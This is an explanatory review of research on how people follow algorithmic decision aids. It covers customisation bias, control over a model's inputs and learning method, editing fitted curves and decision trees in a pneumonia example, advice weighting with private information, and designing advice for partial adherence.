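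Effort could also explain the higher agreement. People value things more when they have helped to make them, which psychologists call the IKEA effect, and the same may be true of recommendations. Or people may be too tired after comparing 27 statistics to scrutinise the recommendation. Solomon didn't test either idea. A further experiment could have half of the people with borrowed settings enter them by hand. If that raised their agreement, effort would matter even when people didn't choose the settings.

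People may also use the settings to confirm what they already think. A participant who favours the away team because of its pitcher might set the model to emphasise pitching, then treat its recommendation of that team as a second opinion. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, cites earlier research in which people became more certain when AI advice agreed with their first judgement.

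Solomon looked for signs that people had picked statistics to suit a hunch by counting how many of the emphasised statistics favoured the recommended team. People agreed with the recommendation more when more of these statistics favoured that team, but this was about equally true of people with borrowed settings, who hadn't picked their own statistics. Solomon concludes that confirmation doesn't explain this pattern, which the dissertation calls consistency bias.

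It is hard to be sure that confirmation caused the extra agreement, because the estimated difference between the groups was imprecise and nobody recorded participants' hunches before they saw the advice. The pattern also may not be a bias. If four of the five emphasised statistics favour the recommended team, that is some reason to think it will win.

Sham settings don't always have much effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, gave some of their 762 participants a "popularity" slider that only shuffled a Twitter feed. An earlier study had found that a similar slider raised satisfaction with the feed by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu and colleagues estimated an increase of 0.13 points. Only 28% of the people given the sham slider used it. Those who did probably felt slightly more in control and slightly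 more satisfied, but merely having it on the screen seemed to have no effect. This doesn't conflict with the baseball result, which concerned agreement rather than satisfaction and came from participants who had to choose settings for every game. But the smaller effect is a reason to repeat the baseball experiment with more people, since only 49 chose settings in the original.

### Exercise advice with working settings

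In the exercise experiment, the settings actually changed the recommendations. In each of ten rounds, participants picked one of 44 activities to suit a set of preferences that Solomon had assigned. One set gave 30 points if the activity was fun, 20 if it was low in cardio, 15 if it didn't need a group, 10 if it was convenient and 5 if it was easy. Bowling counted as fun, low in cardio and easy, but it needed a group and wasn't convenient, so it earned 30 + 20 + 5 = 55 points out of a possible 80. Assigning the preferences and paying people for meeting them let Solomon score their choices objectively.

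People who configured the aid set a level between −2 and 2 for each of three things: how intense the workout was, how sociable it was, and whether it exercised the lower or upper body. They also ranked the three by importance. The aid then scored every activity:

similarity = 1 − √(Σ w²d² / Σ w²)

Here w is 3 for the most important setting, 2 for the next and 1 for the last, and d is the gap between the chosen level and the activity's rating, divided by 3. (The dissertation prints 1 − d where this formula has d, but that would put the worst matches first, so it is presumably a slip.)

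Suppose someone asks for an intensity of 2, a sociability of 1 and a muscle group of 0, in that order of importance. Basketball has ratings of 1.47, 0.35 and −0.13, so it scores 0.82. Bowling has an intensity rating of −2.75 and scores −0.27. The aid showed the five activities with the highest scores.

The analysis covers 148 people in four groups. One group had no aid, and another saw recommendations based on their own settings. A third saw a fixed list they couldn't influence, which came from pilot participants who had configured the aid for the same preferences. The last group saw both lists side by side. The advice was similar in quality, and the average recommendation was worth 46.5 points for people who used only their own settings and 45.0 for people who saw only the fixed list.

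People who used their own settings were more likely to choose a recommended activity. Their odds of doing so were about 1.7 times those of people with the fixed list, after adjusting for recommendation quality and general trust in decision aids. For example, if 60% of people with the fixed list chose a recommended activity, odds 1.7 times as high would mean 72%. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.0 to 2.9, so the result is barely significant. Solomon measured general trust after the task, so using the aid could already have changed it.

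The group with both lists showed a larger difference. They chose an activity from their own list in 67% of rounds and from the fixed list in 37%. Both figures include the 27% of rounds in which the activity was on both lists. When it was on only one list, it was on their own 79% of the time. The fixed list didn't significantly reduce how often people chose from their own list, although Solomon had hoped it would act as a second opinion and make them less attached to their own.

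Some of this agreement may not be bias. Someone who already has basketball in mind can ask for an intense workout, get basketball and choose it. That counts as agreement, but the person has influenced the aid rather than the other way round. Making the lists equally good doesn't rule this out, because two activities can earn the same points when the person was thinking of only one of them. The baseball experiment avoided this because its settings couldn't change the advice.

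An illusion of control is unlikely to explain the participants' extra agreement in the exercise experiment, because they had a lot of control. Solomon cites research by Gino and colleagues, who found that people overestimate their control when they have little and tend to underestimate it when they have a lot.

None of the four groups made significantly better choices than the others, and people without the aid did as well as those with it. The recommendations still influenced people. For each extra point the average recommendation was worth, participants with the aid earned about half a point more. Poor recommendations seem to have cancelled out the gains from good ones.

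The extra agreement may also fade. Among people who saw only their own recommendations, agreement rose for the first few rounds and then slowly fell. Unlike the baseball participants, they saw their score after every round, so they could find out when the advice had been poor.

### Feeling that you understand the logic

After the exercise task, participants rated their understanding of the aid on a five-point scale. People who had configured it averaged 3.9 for understanding why it made its suggestions, compared with 3.4 for people with the fixed list. For the clarity of its logic, the averages were 3.8 and 3.2. Configuring the aid seems to make people feel they understand it better. Solomon didn't test whether they actually did, and the people with the fixed list weren't told where it came from.

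People who felt they understood the aid agreed with it more. Each extra point on their rating of how well they understood why it made its suggestions was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of agreement, and each extra point on their rating of how clear its logic was with about 1.4 times the odds. This held after adjusting for people's group and the average quality of the recommendations they received. Solomon calls this pattern transparency bias, because people who receive equally good advice should be equally willing to follow it.

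This result is much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would be for the idea that people follow transparent models more. Solomon didn't control who felt they understood the aid, so the people who did may have differed in other ways. For example, people who generally trusted decision aids also tended to say they understood this one (the correlations were about 0.43 to 0.45). Trust predicted agreement too, but Solomon left it out of this analysis because it overlapped with the understanding ratings. Trusting people may have given higher understanding ratings and followed more advice without one causing the other.

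Another problem is that participants rated their understanding after all ten rounds of choices and scores. Someone who had followed the aid throughout might justify that choice by saying its logic was clear, and someone who had scored well might credit the aid. Solomon acknowledges both possibilities.

In the house-price experiments, by contrast, researchers randomly chose who saw the formula. Trusting people were therefore about equally common in the groups with and without it, and seeing it made little difference to how closely people followed the model on ordinary apartments. Both results could be right, because feeling that you understand a model isn't the same as being able to read it. In the sales-forecasting study, the people who claimed to understand the model best had seen nothing of how it worked. To test whether transparency itself mattered in the exercise task, Solomon could have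 shown the similarity formula to a random half of each group.

### Professionals, and trees instead of weights

All of Solomon's participants were using the aid for the first time. In a later paper, *Heterogeneity in Customization of Recommender Systems By Users with Homogenous Preferences* (2016), Solomon found that new users with similar preferences configured a recommender in very different ways, and continued to do so after their first few attempts. A doctor who had adjusted the same model for years might know which settings worked and judge its advice more critically, but she might also have become more attached to it.

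Stremic, Thiele and Jackson (2018) found the opposite of customisation bias among people with relevant experience. Their study, *Examining the Effects of Experience and Customization on Decision Aid Use*, asked 372 hiring professionals to make 20 choices between pairs of job applicants, using scores for cognitive ability, conscientiousness and an interview. The researchers randomly decided who could adjust the weights that a decision aid gave to these scores. Those who could adjust the weights matched the aid's choices less often, although the researchers had predicted the reverse.

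The two studies may have measured different things. The hiring study's poster doesn't make clear whether "the aid" means the original version or the one each manager had adjusted. If it means the original, a manager who doubled the weight on interviews and then followed every new recommendation would count as departing from the aid. A more recent study, Kilburn and Jackson's *Algorithm Aversion Persists* (2025), found that being able to customise a decision aid had no significant effect on how much people trusted it.

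In all of these experiments where the details are known, people changed weights, target levels or points of emphasis. The effect of such a change on any one recommendation is hard to trace, which is partly why Solomon's baseball participants could believe that buttons that did nothing had an effect. Changes to a decision tree are easier to trace. If the doctor raises the age cutoff in the pneumonia tree from 65 to 70, she can work out exactly whose recommendation will change. Patients aged 65 to 69 who live alone and don't have low blood pressure will now go home. She would notice straight away if the change had no effect. When the tree recommends sending home a 67-year-old who lives alone, she would also know that her cutoff was the reason, which might make her defend the recommendation or look at the patient again.

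## Choosing the inputs, the learning method or the tree itself

Moving the age cutoff changes one number in a finished tree. A hospital could also involve its doctors earlier, before the computer has fitted anything, or let them make bigger changes afterwards. For the pneumonia model, the options might look like this:

| What the doctor decides | Example |
|---|---|
| Which inputs the model uses | Leave out whether the patient lives alone |
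| Which learning method fits the model | Ask for a points score instead of a tree |
| The value of an uncertain input | Correct an estimate of how much help the patient will have at home |
| The shape of the fitted model | Flatten an odd dip in the effect of age |
| The tree's questions | Replace question 3 with one about oxygen levels |

The doctor can predict how her choice will affect a particular patient if she edits a readable model that the computer has already fitted. She can't if she chooses the inputs or the learning method, because the computer still has to fit the model afterwards.

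### What the model learns from, and how

Cheng and Chouldechova tested the effects of letting people change a model's inputs or choose the algorithm that would learn from the data (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, 2023). They recruited participants online through Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Choosing the algorithm made people less averse to using the resulting model, but changing the inputs did not.

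This result is slightly odd, because a doctor probably has much firmer views on whether living alone matters for a patient with pneumonia than on whether to use a regression or a tree. If people wanted to customise a model to add their own knowledge, choosing the inputs should have helped more than choosing the algorithm. Perhaps picking an algorithm feels like a bigger decision, or perhaps people who drop an input worry about losing something useful.

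The two kinds of choice may also differ less than the result suggests. Even if one effect is statistically significant and another isn't, the difference between them can be due to chance. The German share-price experiment illustrates this problem. One group of students could adjust the program's forecasts, while another group of 53 could choose how heavily the program weighted investor mood, one of its four inputs. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022) report in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process* that 58% of those who could change the weighting chose the program, compared with 69% of those who could adjust its forecasts and 44% of those who had no influence. They conclude that influence over the input doesn't work as well as influence over the output.

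That may be right, but the groups were small. The published counts give input control a 14-point advantage over no control (95% interval about −5 to +33) and output control an 11-point advantage over input control (−8 to +29). So setting the weights could have had no effect, or it could have worked as well as adjusting the forecasts.

Cheng and Chouldechova also gave some people both output control and process control, their name for a say in how the model is made. Having both reduced aversion no more than having either alone. This fits Dietvorst's finding that people allowed to move a forecast by two percentiles chose the model about as often as people allowed to move it by ten. Some control seems to be enough, so if a hospital's doctors can already override the tree, letting them customise it too might persuade few more of them to use it.

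They also tried to replicate earlier work on output control, and only partly confirmed its results. In a workshop version, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), they draw on their use of both websites to discuss how hard it is to replicate crowdsourced studies of people working with AI. Workers on different sites may differ in how carefully they read instructions or how many similar experiments they have done, which matters when the treatment is a sentence or two about what workers may change.

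The finding about output control has enough other support, including the bike-rental experiment, to remain credible even with a shaky replication. The finding about learning methods has less support, although *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites studies from 2002 and 2018 in which letting people choose the forecasting model and its settings could raise satisfaction and reduce later adjustments. According to the same review, people don't always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst, which would be useful for a doctor choosing among several models when one is clearly bad.

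Cheng and Chouldechova measured how willing people were to use a model, so their results don't show how closely people who choose its learning method follow its advice.

### Who picks the inputs

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024) did look at individual recommendations. Its 216 participants, recruited in Britain, judged whether 20 patients had cardiovascular disease and whether the home team had won 20 football matches. They saw twelve facts about each case, with the six that the model used highlighted. After making a decision, they saw the model's advice only if it disagreed with them, and could then switch. The researchers counted how often they switched.

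Half the participants could choose who would select the model's six inputs for each task: an algorithm, an expert in the field, or both together. The software picked at random for the other half. The choice was a sham, like the settings in Solomon's baseball experiment, because the six inputs were the same whichever option was picked, so everyone received the same advice.

People asked for the expert and the algorithm together in 48% of choices, the expert alone in 32% and the algorithm alone in 20%. But neither the method nor being allowed to choose it significantly affected how often they switched to the advice.

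In Kornowicz and Thommes's published regression, being able to choose multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.17, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.69. That is an increase of roughly 3 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to +9. These results rule out a very large effect, but not one of the size that earlier work suggests. Solomon found 7 points more agreement for baseball settings, although the two studies measured agreement differently.

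Their participants also had less control than Solomon's, because they chose only who would select the inputs, not the inputs themselves. Someone who asks for an expert and then sees that the model uses cholesterol but not smoking may not feel she has customised anything.

The researchers also suggest that the null result arose because participants could read the list of inputs, although the model, built with XGBoost, was otherwise opaque. A person who can see that a heart-disease model uses age, weight and blood pressure can judge whether those inputs are sensible without knowing who chose them. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that an expert's involvement matters most when the inputs are hidden. It could also help to reconcile this result with the one at Tapestry, where allocators accepted more advice from a network that colleagues had helped to develop and that they couldn't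 inspect.

The two tasks differed much more than the methods did:

| | Heart disease | Football |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions that were right | 63% | 46% |
| Advice that was right when it disagreed with the person | 53% | 69% |
| Times people switched to the advice | 54% | 38% |

People followed the advice more on heart disease, where it was barely better than chance in the cases that mattered, and less on football, where it would have helped them a lot. Nobody told them how accurate the model was, and they got no feedback until the end. They switched less often when they were more confident in their own answer, by about 5 percentage points for every 10 points of confidence on a 100-point scale. British participants may have felt they knew football, although their first guesses were slightly worse than chance.

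Kilburn and Jackson found that customisation had no effect on trust, which fits these weak results. They also found that prior experience lowered trust. A customisable aid could still, in principle, change what people do without changing how much they trust it, because trust and adherence can differ, as the intensive-care doctors in Vienna showed.

### Correcting a forecast before the model uses it

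Some models take a forecast as an input. An inventory algorithm, for instance, calculates how much of each product to stock from an estimate of how much customers will buy. Staff who disagree with the result can change the stock order, which is output control, or change the estimate and have the algorithm recalculate the order.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied the second approach in a field experiment at the car-parts chain mentioned earlier. When merchants could override the demand forecasts that went into the inventory algorithm, profits were 4.92% higher on average than when the company relied on automation alone. A web appendix lists 17,476 products from 96 suppliers, but only 24 merchants. These merchants may have been unusually good at their jobs, so another chain might gain less.

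Suppose the system forecasts that the chain will sell 40 sets of a certain brake pad next year. A merchant knows that a popular car is reaching the age at which its pads wear out, so she raises the forecast to 60. The algorithm recalculates and adds the pads to several more shops. She changes only the demand forecast, which she knows about, and the algorithm works out which shops should stock the pads. An allocator who overrules a recommendation of six handbags, by contrast, has to estimate demand and work out the allocation in her head.

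Kesavan and colleagues also found support for an idea from earlier research, that a more accurate forecast needn't bring more profit. Ordinary accuracy measures treat ten units too many and ten units too few as equally bad. But if a part earned, say, £60 a sale and took up little room, running out would be much worse than having one left over. A merchant who slightly raised the forecasts for such parts could make them less accurate and still make the company money, but her changes would count as mistakes in a study that measured only accuracy.

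The experiment measured profit, so none of this shows whether the merchants followed the algorithm more because they could correct its inputs. If a merchant raises the forecast to 60 and then accepts the algorithm's final recommendation, she has followed it perfectly, even though she changed it.

Kawaguchi (*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, 2021) measured whether workers at a drinks vending-machine business in Japan followed an algorithm's advice on which products to put in each machine. The workers had an incentive to increase sales, but on average they were reluctant to follow the advice. They became more willing once the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account.

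This looks like good evidence for a kind of customisation, and it comes from people doing their actual jobs. A worker who fills the vending machine outside a school may have a fair idea of how a new iced tea will sell there. Giving the model an estimate that only the worker has is very different from ticking or unticking an input, so this result may not contradict the online finding that changing the inputs doesn't help.

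Workers may also follow the algorithm more because adding their forecasts moves its advice towards what they already wanted to do. In an invented example, the algorithm forecasts that the iced tea will sell 30 cans a week, and the worker forecasts 50. If the algorithm gives both forecasts equal weight, its new forecast is 40, which may be enough for it to recommend the tea. The worker stocks it, as she would have done without any advice, so her conformity rises because the advice has changed.

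A company could separate the two explanations by using every worker's forecasts in the algorithm but telling only a random half of the workers that theirs were used. The advice would be equally close to both groups' opinions, so a difference in how often they followed it would come from knowing that they had contributed.

The workers said the extra work was their main reason for not following the advice, according to HKUST (2022), a university in Hong Kong. Changing the products in a vending machine takes time, and making the algorithm readable or customisable doesn't shorten the job. Kawaguchi's non-experimental comparisons also suggest that workers conformed more when sales were volatile. The bread-shop result was similar, with people following the algorithm more when demand was erratic.

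### Editing a fitted curve

In the choices so far, the computer does the fitting. With an additive model, a user can also redraw the plot for one input by hand to change the result.

Suppose a hospital uses an additive model that gives each pneumonia patient a risk score and recommends admission at 20 points or more. The effect of age climbs steadily to +12 at 86, falls to +4 at 87 and 88, and is back at +12 from 89. An 88-year-old man has 14 points from his other inputs:

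before the edit: 14 + 4 = 18, send home

after the edit: 14 + 12 = 26, admit

A doctor looking at the plot asks why risk should drop at age 87. The records contain only six patients aged 87 or 88, all of whom recovered. She drags the dip up to +12, which adds 8 points to the scores of patients of those two ages and leaves all other scores unchanged.

Removing the dip can make the model less accurate, because the dip might be real. If the hospital sends all patients aged 87 and 88 to a specialist ward, they may do well because of the extra care. The model would then predict their outcomes correctly, but its low score would be a bad reason to send them home. So the doctor would be right to remove the dip, even though a tool that rated edits by accuracy on the hospital's records would rate hers as a change for the worse.

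The other danger comes from inputs that overlap. The long formula in the house-price experiments had a negative weight on total rooms, which corrected for rooms already counted as bedrooms and bathrooms. Somebody allowed to edit that formula might well have mistaken the negative weight for an error and made it positive, and the model would then have overestimated the prices of large apartments. After changing one effect, the user may need to have the computer refit the others, and then she can no longer be sure that only one thing has changed.

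### Swapping one question

Editing a tree has wider consequences than editing a curve, because each answer in the tree decides which question comes next. How the computer originally chose the questions also matters.

A tree-growing algorithm usually starts with all past patients in one group. It tries every available question, keeps the one that best separates patients who needed admission from those who didn't, and repeats the process within each of the two resulting groups until further questions stop helping. In an interactive tool, the program lists the best few questions with their scores at each step, and the user picks one. The user can also replace a question in a finished tree and have the program regrow the part below it.

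Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 patients and knows in hindsight which of them needed admission. The first two questions of the pneumonia tree settle the recommendation for 600 of them. The tree admits the 120 with low blood pressure, of whom 102 needed admission. It sends home the 480 others who are under 65, of whom 432 didn't need admission. Its recommendations are therefore correct for 102 + 432 = 534 of the 600.

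The other 400 patients are 65 or older with a blood pressure of at least 100, and 170 of them needed admission. The table compares three possibilities for question 3, where yes means admission and no means going home.

| Question 3 | Yes (needed admission) | No (needed admission) | Correct out of 400 | Accuracy of whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the patient live alone? | 160 (112) | 240 (58) | 112 + 182 = 294 | 82.8% |
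| Is blood oxygen below 93%? | 150 (106) | 250 (64) | 106 + 186 = 292 | 82.6% |
| Did the patient come by ambulance? | 180 (94) | 220 (76) | 94 + 144 = 238 | 77.2% |

Many algorithms score a question by how mixed it leaves the groups, instead of by counting correct answers. A common measure is Gini impurity, which for two outcomes is

impurity = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of a group that needed admission. It is 0 when everyone in the group is alike and 0.5 when they split evenly. The 400 patients start at 0.489. Averaged over the two groups it produces, the question about living alone brings this down to 0.388, the oxygen question to 0.394 and the ambulance question only to 0.473.

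So the algorithm chooses the question about living alone, but by a narrow margin. The tree with the oxygen question gets two fewer patients right out of 1,000, and a slightly different set of records could easily have put it ahead. The doctor, who noticed earlier that none of the three questions concerned oxygen, could therefore swap that question in with almost no loss of accuracy. A colleague who thinks the tree should ask about ambulances would lose 5.6 points by making that change, and the program could show him the loss before he saved it.

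Two trees can be almost equally accurate and still make different recommendations for many patients. Suppose 90 of the 400 patients live alone and have normal oxygen, while another 80 have low oxygen and live with someone. The two trees disagree about all 170, or 17% of the hospital's pneumonia patients. The original tree is correct for 86 of them and the oxygen tree for 84.

Compared with the original tree, the oxygen tree sends home six more patients who needed admission and admits four fewer who didn't. If the hospital thinks wrongly sending someone home is much worse than wasting a bed, the two-patient difference understates the original tree's advantage.

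### Picking from many good trees

Building a tree question by question has a drawback. A user who makes one poor choice near the top can spend the rest of the session trying to make up for it. The alternative is for the computer to do the searching first. It looks for every tree up to a certain size whose accuracy is close to the best it can find, and the user then chooses among them. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. In symbols, it contains every tree t for which

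accuracy(t) ≥ best accuracy − ε

where ε is the loss that the hospital will tolerate. If the original tree is the best available and ε is one percentage point, the threshold is 81.8%. The oxygen tree qualifies and the ambulance tree doesn't.

An advantage of choosing from a set of trees is that the doctor can't pick one that did more than a point worse than the best tree on past patients, whatever her preferences. Output control with a tight limit on each change offers similar protection, but choosing a tree still leaves her free to override it by any amount for an individual patient.

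Such a set can be enormous, partly because it contains many near-copies. A tree that splits patients at age 65 may have near-copies that split at 64 and 66. Nobody will read thousands of trees, so a tool needs filters. The doctor could request trees that have at most four leaves, use oxygen as an input and leave out where the patient lives, then compare the few that remain.

The accuracy figures also need to be checked on patients whose records the computer didn't use, because with enough trees to choose from, some will look good by luck. The threshold applies to the average patient, so a tree can meet it and still do badly for some groups, such as the very old.

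### Which tree is the doctor following?

A doctor who replaces a question in a decision tree may well follow the new tree more often than the old one, but that increase could mean much less than it seems to.

Suppose she already decides as the oxygen tree would. She sends home patients over 65 with normal blood pressure and oxygen, whether or not they live alone. If the hospital gives her the original tree, she overrides it for the 170 patients on whom the two trees disagree, so her adherence is 83%. If the hospital lets her swap the question, her adherence is 100%, but her decisions are the same, and 82.6% of them are correct in both cases.

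The result would be very different for a colleague who ignores the tree when it leaves out oxygen because he thinks the omission is silly. If his own judgement is right for 75% of patients, and he follows the tree once oxygen is included, his accuracy rises to 82.6%. To tell him apart from a doctor who has merely made the tree match her own habits, the hospital would need to hide the tree's recommendation for a random set of patients.

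The experiments above mostly concern inputs, weights, learning methods and forecasts. None asked people to redraw a tree and then recorded how often they followed it. A suitable test would also need to separate the effect of choosing a tree from the effect of liking it. Every doctor would rate the original tree and the oxygen tree. A random third would then choose one to use, another third would receive the tree they had rated higher, with no mention of the ratings, and the rest would receive the one they had rated lower.

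If doctors were as likely to follow a preferred tree when they were given it as when they chose it, the hospital could get the benefit by asking its staff which questions they consider sensible and building one tree for everybody. If doctors who chose their tree followed it more often, including for patients it got wrong, that would be customisation bias, and the hospital might prefer not to give the editing tool to the people who use the tree.

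## When following the recommendation gives the better decision

Suppose the hospital lets its doctors choose their own trees, and they follow those trees more often as a result. Their decisions will improve only if the trees are right in the cases where the doctors change their minds. When a doctor and a tree disagree about whether to admit a patient, exactly one of them is right. Following the tree in more of these cases helps if it is right in more than half of them and hurts if it is right in fewer. (In the British experiment described earlier, it would have helped a lot with football but hardly at all with heart disease.)

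But a person doesn't have to treat all disagreements with the model alike. The doctor who knew about the visiting daughter had a good reason to override the tree for that patient, but that doesn't justify overriding it on a hunch for the next one. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) tested whether people make this distinction, using the demand-forecasting experiments mentioned earlier.

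### The same weight for every forecast

In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. They sometimes had private information, meaning something relevant that the algorithm didn't know. Balakrishnan and colleagues expected people to take a weighted average:

decision = w × model's forecast + (1 − w) × own estimate

They also expected w to stay about the same from one product to the next, whether or not the person knew anything useful. They call this naive advice weighting. If the person makes an estimate before seeing the model's, w is the weight of advice.

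In an invented example, a model forecasts that a shop will sell 100 picnic blankets in a week, and the manager thinks 140. In June, she thinks so because there will be a concert in the park across the road, which the model doesn't know about. In July there is no concert, and 140 is a guess. If her w is 0.6, she orders the same number both times:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 140 = 116

If she is right about June and the model is right about July, she is 24 blankets short in June and has 16 too many in July. She followed the model too closely in June, when she knew something useful, and not closely enough in July, when she didn't.

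Telling her to trust the model more wouldn't help, because her error is 40w blankets in June and 40(1 − w) in July, which add up to 40 whatever w is. If she ignored the model in June and copied it in July, she would make no error, even though her average w would be 0.5 and she would be following the model less than before.

The sum comes out differently if she rarely knows anything useful. Suppose only one in ten of her disagreements with the model rests on real information. Her average error is

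0.1 × 40w + 0.9 × 40(1 − w) = 36 − 32w

which falls from 16.8 blankets at w = 0.6 to 4 at w = 1. A company whose staff can't tell their knowledge from their guesses would do better, in that case, to have them copy the model every time.

In the experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues confirmed the tendency towards constant weighting and found that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Averaging two people's guesses at the weight of a cow is sensible if nobody knows which of them is better at guessing, but it becomes a mistake when the person doing the averaging has grounds for knowing whose number is better this time.

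Overrides at work show a similar pattern. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time and profitability fell by 5.8%. Yet the merchants' overrides raised profits on products in their growth stage and lowered them on products in decline. A model has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, so what the merchant knows adds more. (The later experiment in which merchants corrected the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profits on average, and there too the gains were largest for products with less history.)

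### Telling people what the model already knows

The manager needs to know whether the model has already accounted for the concert before she can decide whether to add anything for it. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which inputs the algorithm used, which they call feature transparency. Prediction error fell by 25% because people got better at judging when to depart from the algorithm.

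The algorithm could remain a black box. A list reading "past sales, price, season, weather" doesn't let the manager work out why the forecast is 100, so the model isn't transparent the way the pneumonia tree is. But she can see from the list that concerts aren't included.

That is a much better result than in the house-price experiments, where seeing the whole formula made people's estimates no more accurate. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed. One likely reason for the difference is that participants in the house-price study had no private information. They saw all eight facts that the longer model used, so they could have learned from a list of inputs only which facts the shorter model ignored. A formula also shows its inputs mixed in with the weights, and people who are busy with the weights may not notice what the formula leaves out.

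A list can mislead too. Suppose it includes "local events", but the model records only whether there is one, so it makes the same adjustment for a stadium concert as for a village fête. A manager who sees "local events" on the list may leave the forecast alone when she should have raised it for the concert.

In the third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues targeted the averaging directly by trying to get people to move away from the algorithm's number only when their private information gave them a reason to. This reduced error by 34%.

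To see why it works, suppose the manager's 140 consists of 110 blankets for an ordinary week and 30 for the concert. The model says 100 for an ordinary week. If the model is right about ordinary weeks and she is right about concerts, these are the results:

| Method | Order | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the model | 100 | 30 too few |
| Average, with w = 0.6 | 116 | 14 too few |
| Use her own estimate | 140 | 10 too many |
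| Start from the model and add the concert | 130 | 0 |

Averaging her forecast with the model's reduces the concert's effect from 30 to 12 and keeps part of her error about ordinary weeks. Adding the concert's effect to the model's forecast keeps the full 30 and removes her error.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) had proposed much the same thing for companies that feed people's judgements into a model. It suggests asking people how much to adjust the model's forecast for information the model doesn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. It proves, in simplified mathematical models, that this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. The manager's adjustment of 30 includes only her error about the concert, while her complete forecast of 140 also includes any errors she makes about other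 factors.

A short decision tree suits this way of thinking because its questions are a complete list of its inputs. The doctor can ask what she knows about the patient that the three questions leave out. But she can't add 30 to "admit", because it isn't a number. She has to decide without a scale whether a daughter's two-week visit is enough to reverse the recommendation.

People can also look for signs that a particular recommendation is unreliable. *Warnings and Endorsements* studied how people handle outliers, cases unlike the data a model learned from. Giving people both warnings and endorsements brought their predictions 49% closer to the best possible ones. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises Wang and colleagues' field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators working with an algorithm did better than evaluators or the algorithm alone,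 and the benefit grew considerably when they overrode the algorithm because its output was inconsistent. GPT-4's written rationales seem to have discouraged this kind of override among the screeners of health projects.

Other influences make people follow recommendations more often without helping them tell good ones from bad. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, reports that Snyder and colleagues found people rely on algorithms more when they have to decide quickly. A hospital could increase adherence by rushing its doctors, but they would then have less time to recall relevant facts about a patient.

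### Advice that people may only half follow

So far the recommendation has stayed the same and the person's response has varied. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask whether the model should give different advice if staff are going to follow only some of it.

Their model covers decisions that come in a sequence. At each step, the person either does what the algorithm recommends or falls back on usual practice:

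what happens = p × recommended action + (1 − p) × usual action

Here p is the adherence level, the probability that the person follows the recommendation at that step. Most algorithms choose their advice as if p were 1.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A hospital normally keeps its pneumonia patients in for five days. A model can recommend either of two plans:

- **Two steps.** Send the patient home on day 2, and have a nurse visit on day 4. This is worth 10 points if both steps happen. If the patient goes home and nobody visits, it costs 5 points.
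- **One step.** Send the patient home on day 4, with no visit. This is worth 4 points.

If staff ignore the advice to send the patient home, the patient stays for the usual five days, which is worth 0. With the two-step plan, both steps happen with probability p², and only the first happens with probability p(1 − p). The expected values are

two steps: 10p² − 5p(1 − p) = 15p² − 5p

one step: 4p

The two are equal when 15p = 9, or p = 0.6. Below that, the one-step plan is better.

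| Adherence at each step | Two-step plan | One-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.15 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 4.0 |

A designer who assumes that staff always follow advice will pick the two-step plan, which looks two and a half times as good as the alternative. If staff follow only half the advice, the two-step plan is the worse choice, and if they follow less than a third, it is worse than giving no advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from advice can do unlimited damage. For example, if the penalty for a missed visit were 500 points instead of 5, the two-step plan would be worse than no advice for staff who followed each step 98% of the time.

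The 60% threshold applies only to the second step. If adherence is p₁ for the first step and p₂ for the second, the two-step plan is worth p₁(15p₂ − 5) and the one-step plan 4p₁, so p₁ doesn't affect which is better. A hospital where doctors accept 95% of early discharges but only half of the nurse visits take place should use the one-step plan, or book the visit automatically when the doctor signs the discharge. If staff had to accept or reject the whole plan at once, with adherence p, the two-step plan would be worth 10p and the one-step plan 4p, so the two-step plan would always be better.

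Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe how Sun and colleagues tried something like this in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm told packers which box to use for each order. Packers sometimes chose a smaller box, because the algorithm didn't account for items that fold or squash, and sometimes a larger one, perhaps to save effort. The researchers identified orders where packers were more than 50% likely to overrule the algorithm and changed the recommendation for those. Overruling fell by 19.3%. As with the vending-machine workers, some of that drop may have come from moving the advice towards what people were going to do anyway, but here packing time also fell, by 4.5%.

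People can follow advice partially. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the example of a system that recommends an acceleration to a driver, who may choose a similar one. The designer needs to know the whole range of likely responses to each recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) also design recommendations around people's responses, and they derive algorithms designed to give the best worst-case result using only limited training data.

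Transparency can undermine this approach. Suppose drivers brake only 80% as hard as the system recommends. To get a braking force of 4, the system should recommend 5. A driver who could read the model would see that the 5 was inflated and might discount it further, and the designer would then have to inflate it again. The one-step hospital plan doesn't have this problem, because the hospital can openly tell its doctors that it recommends the later discharge because nurse visits often fall through.

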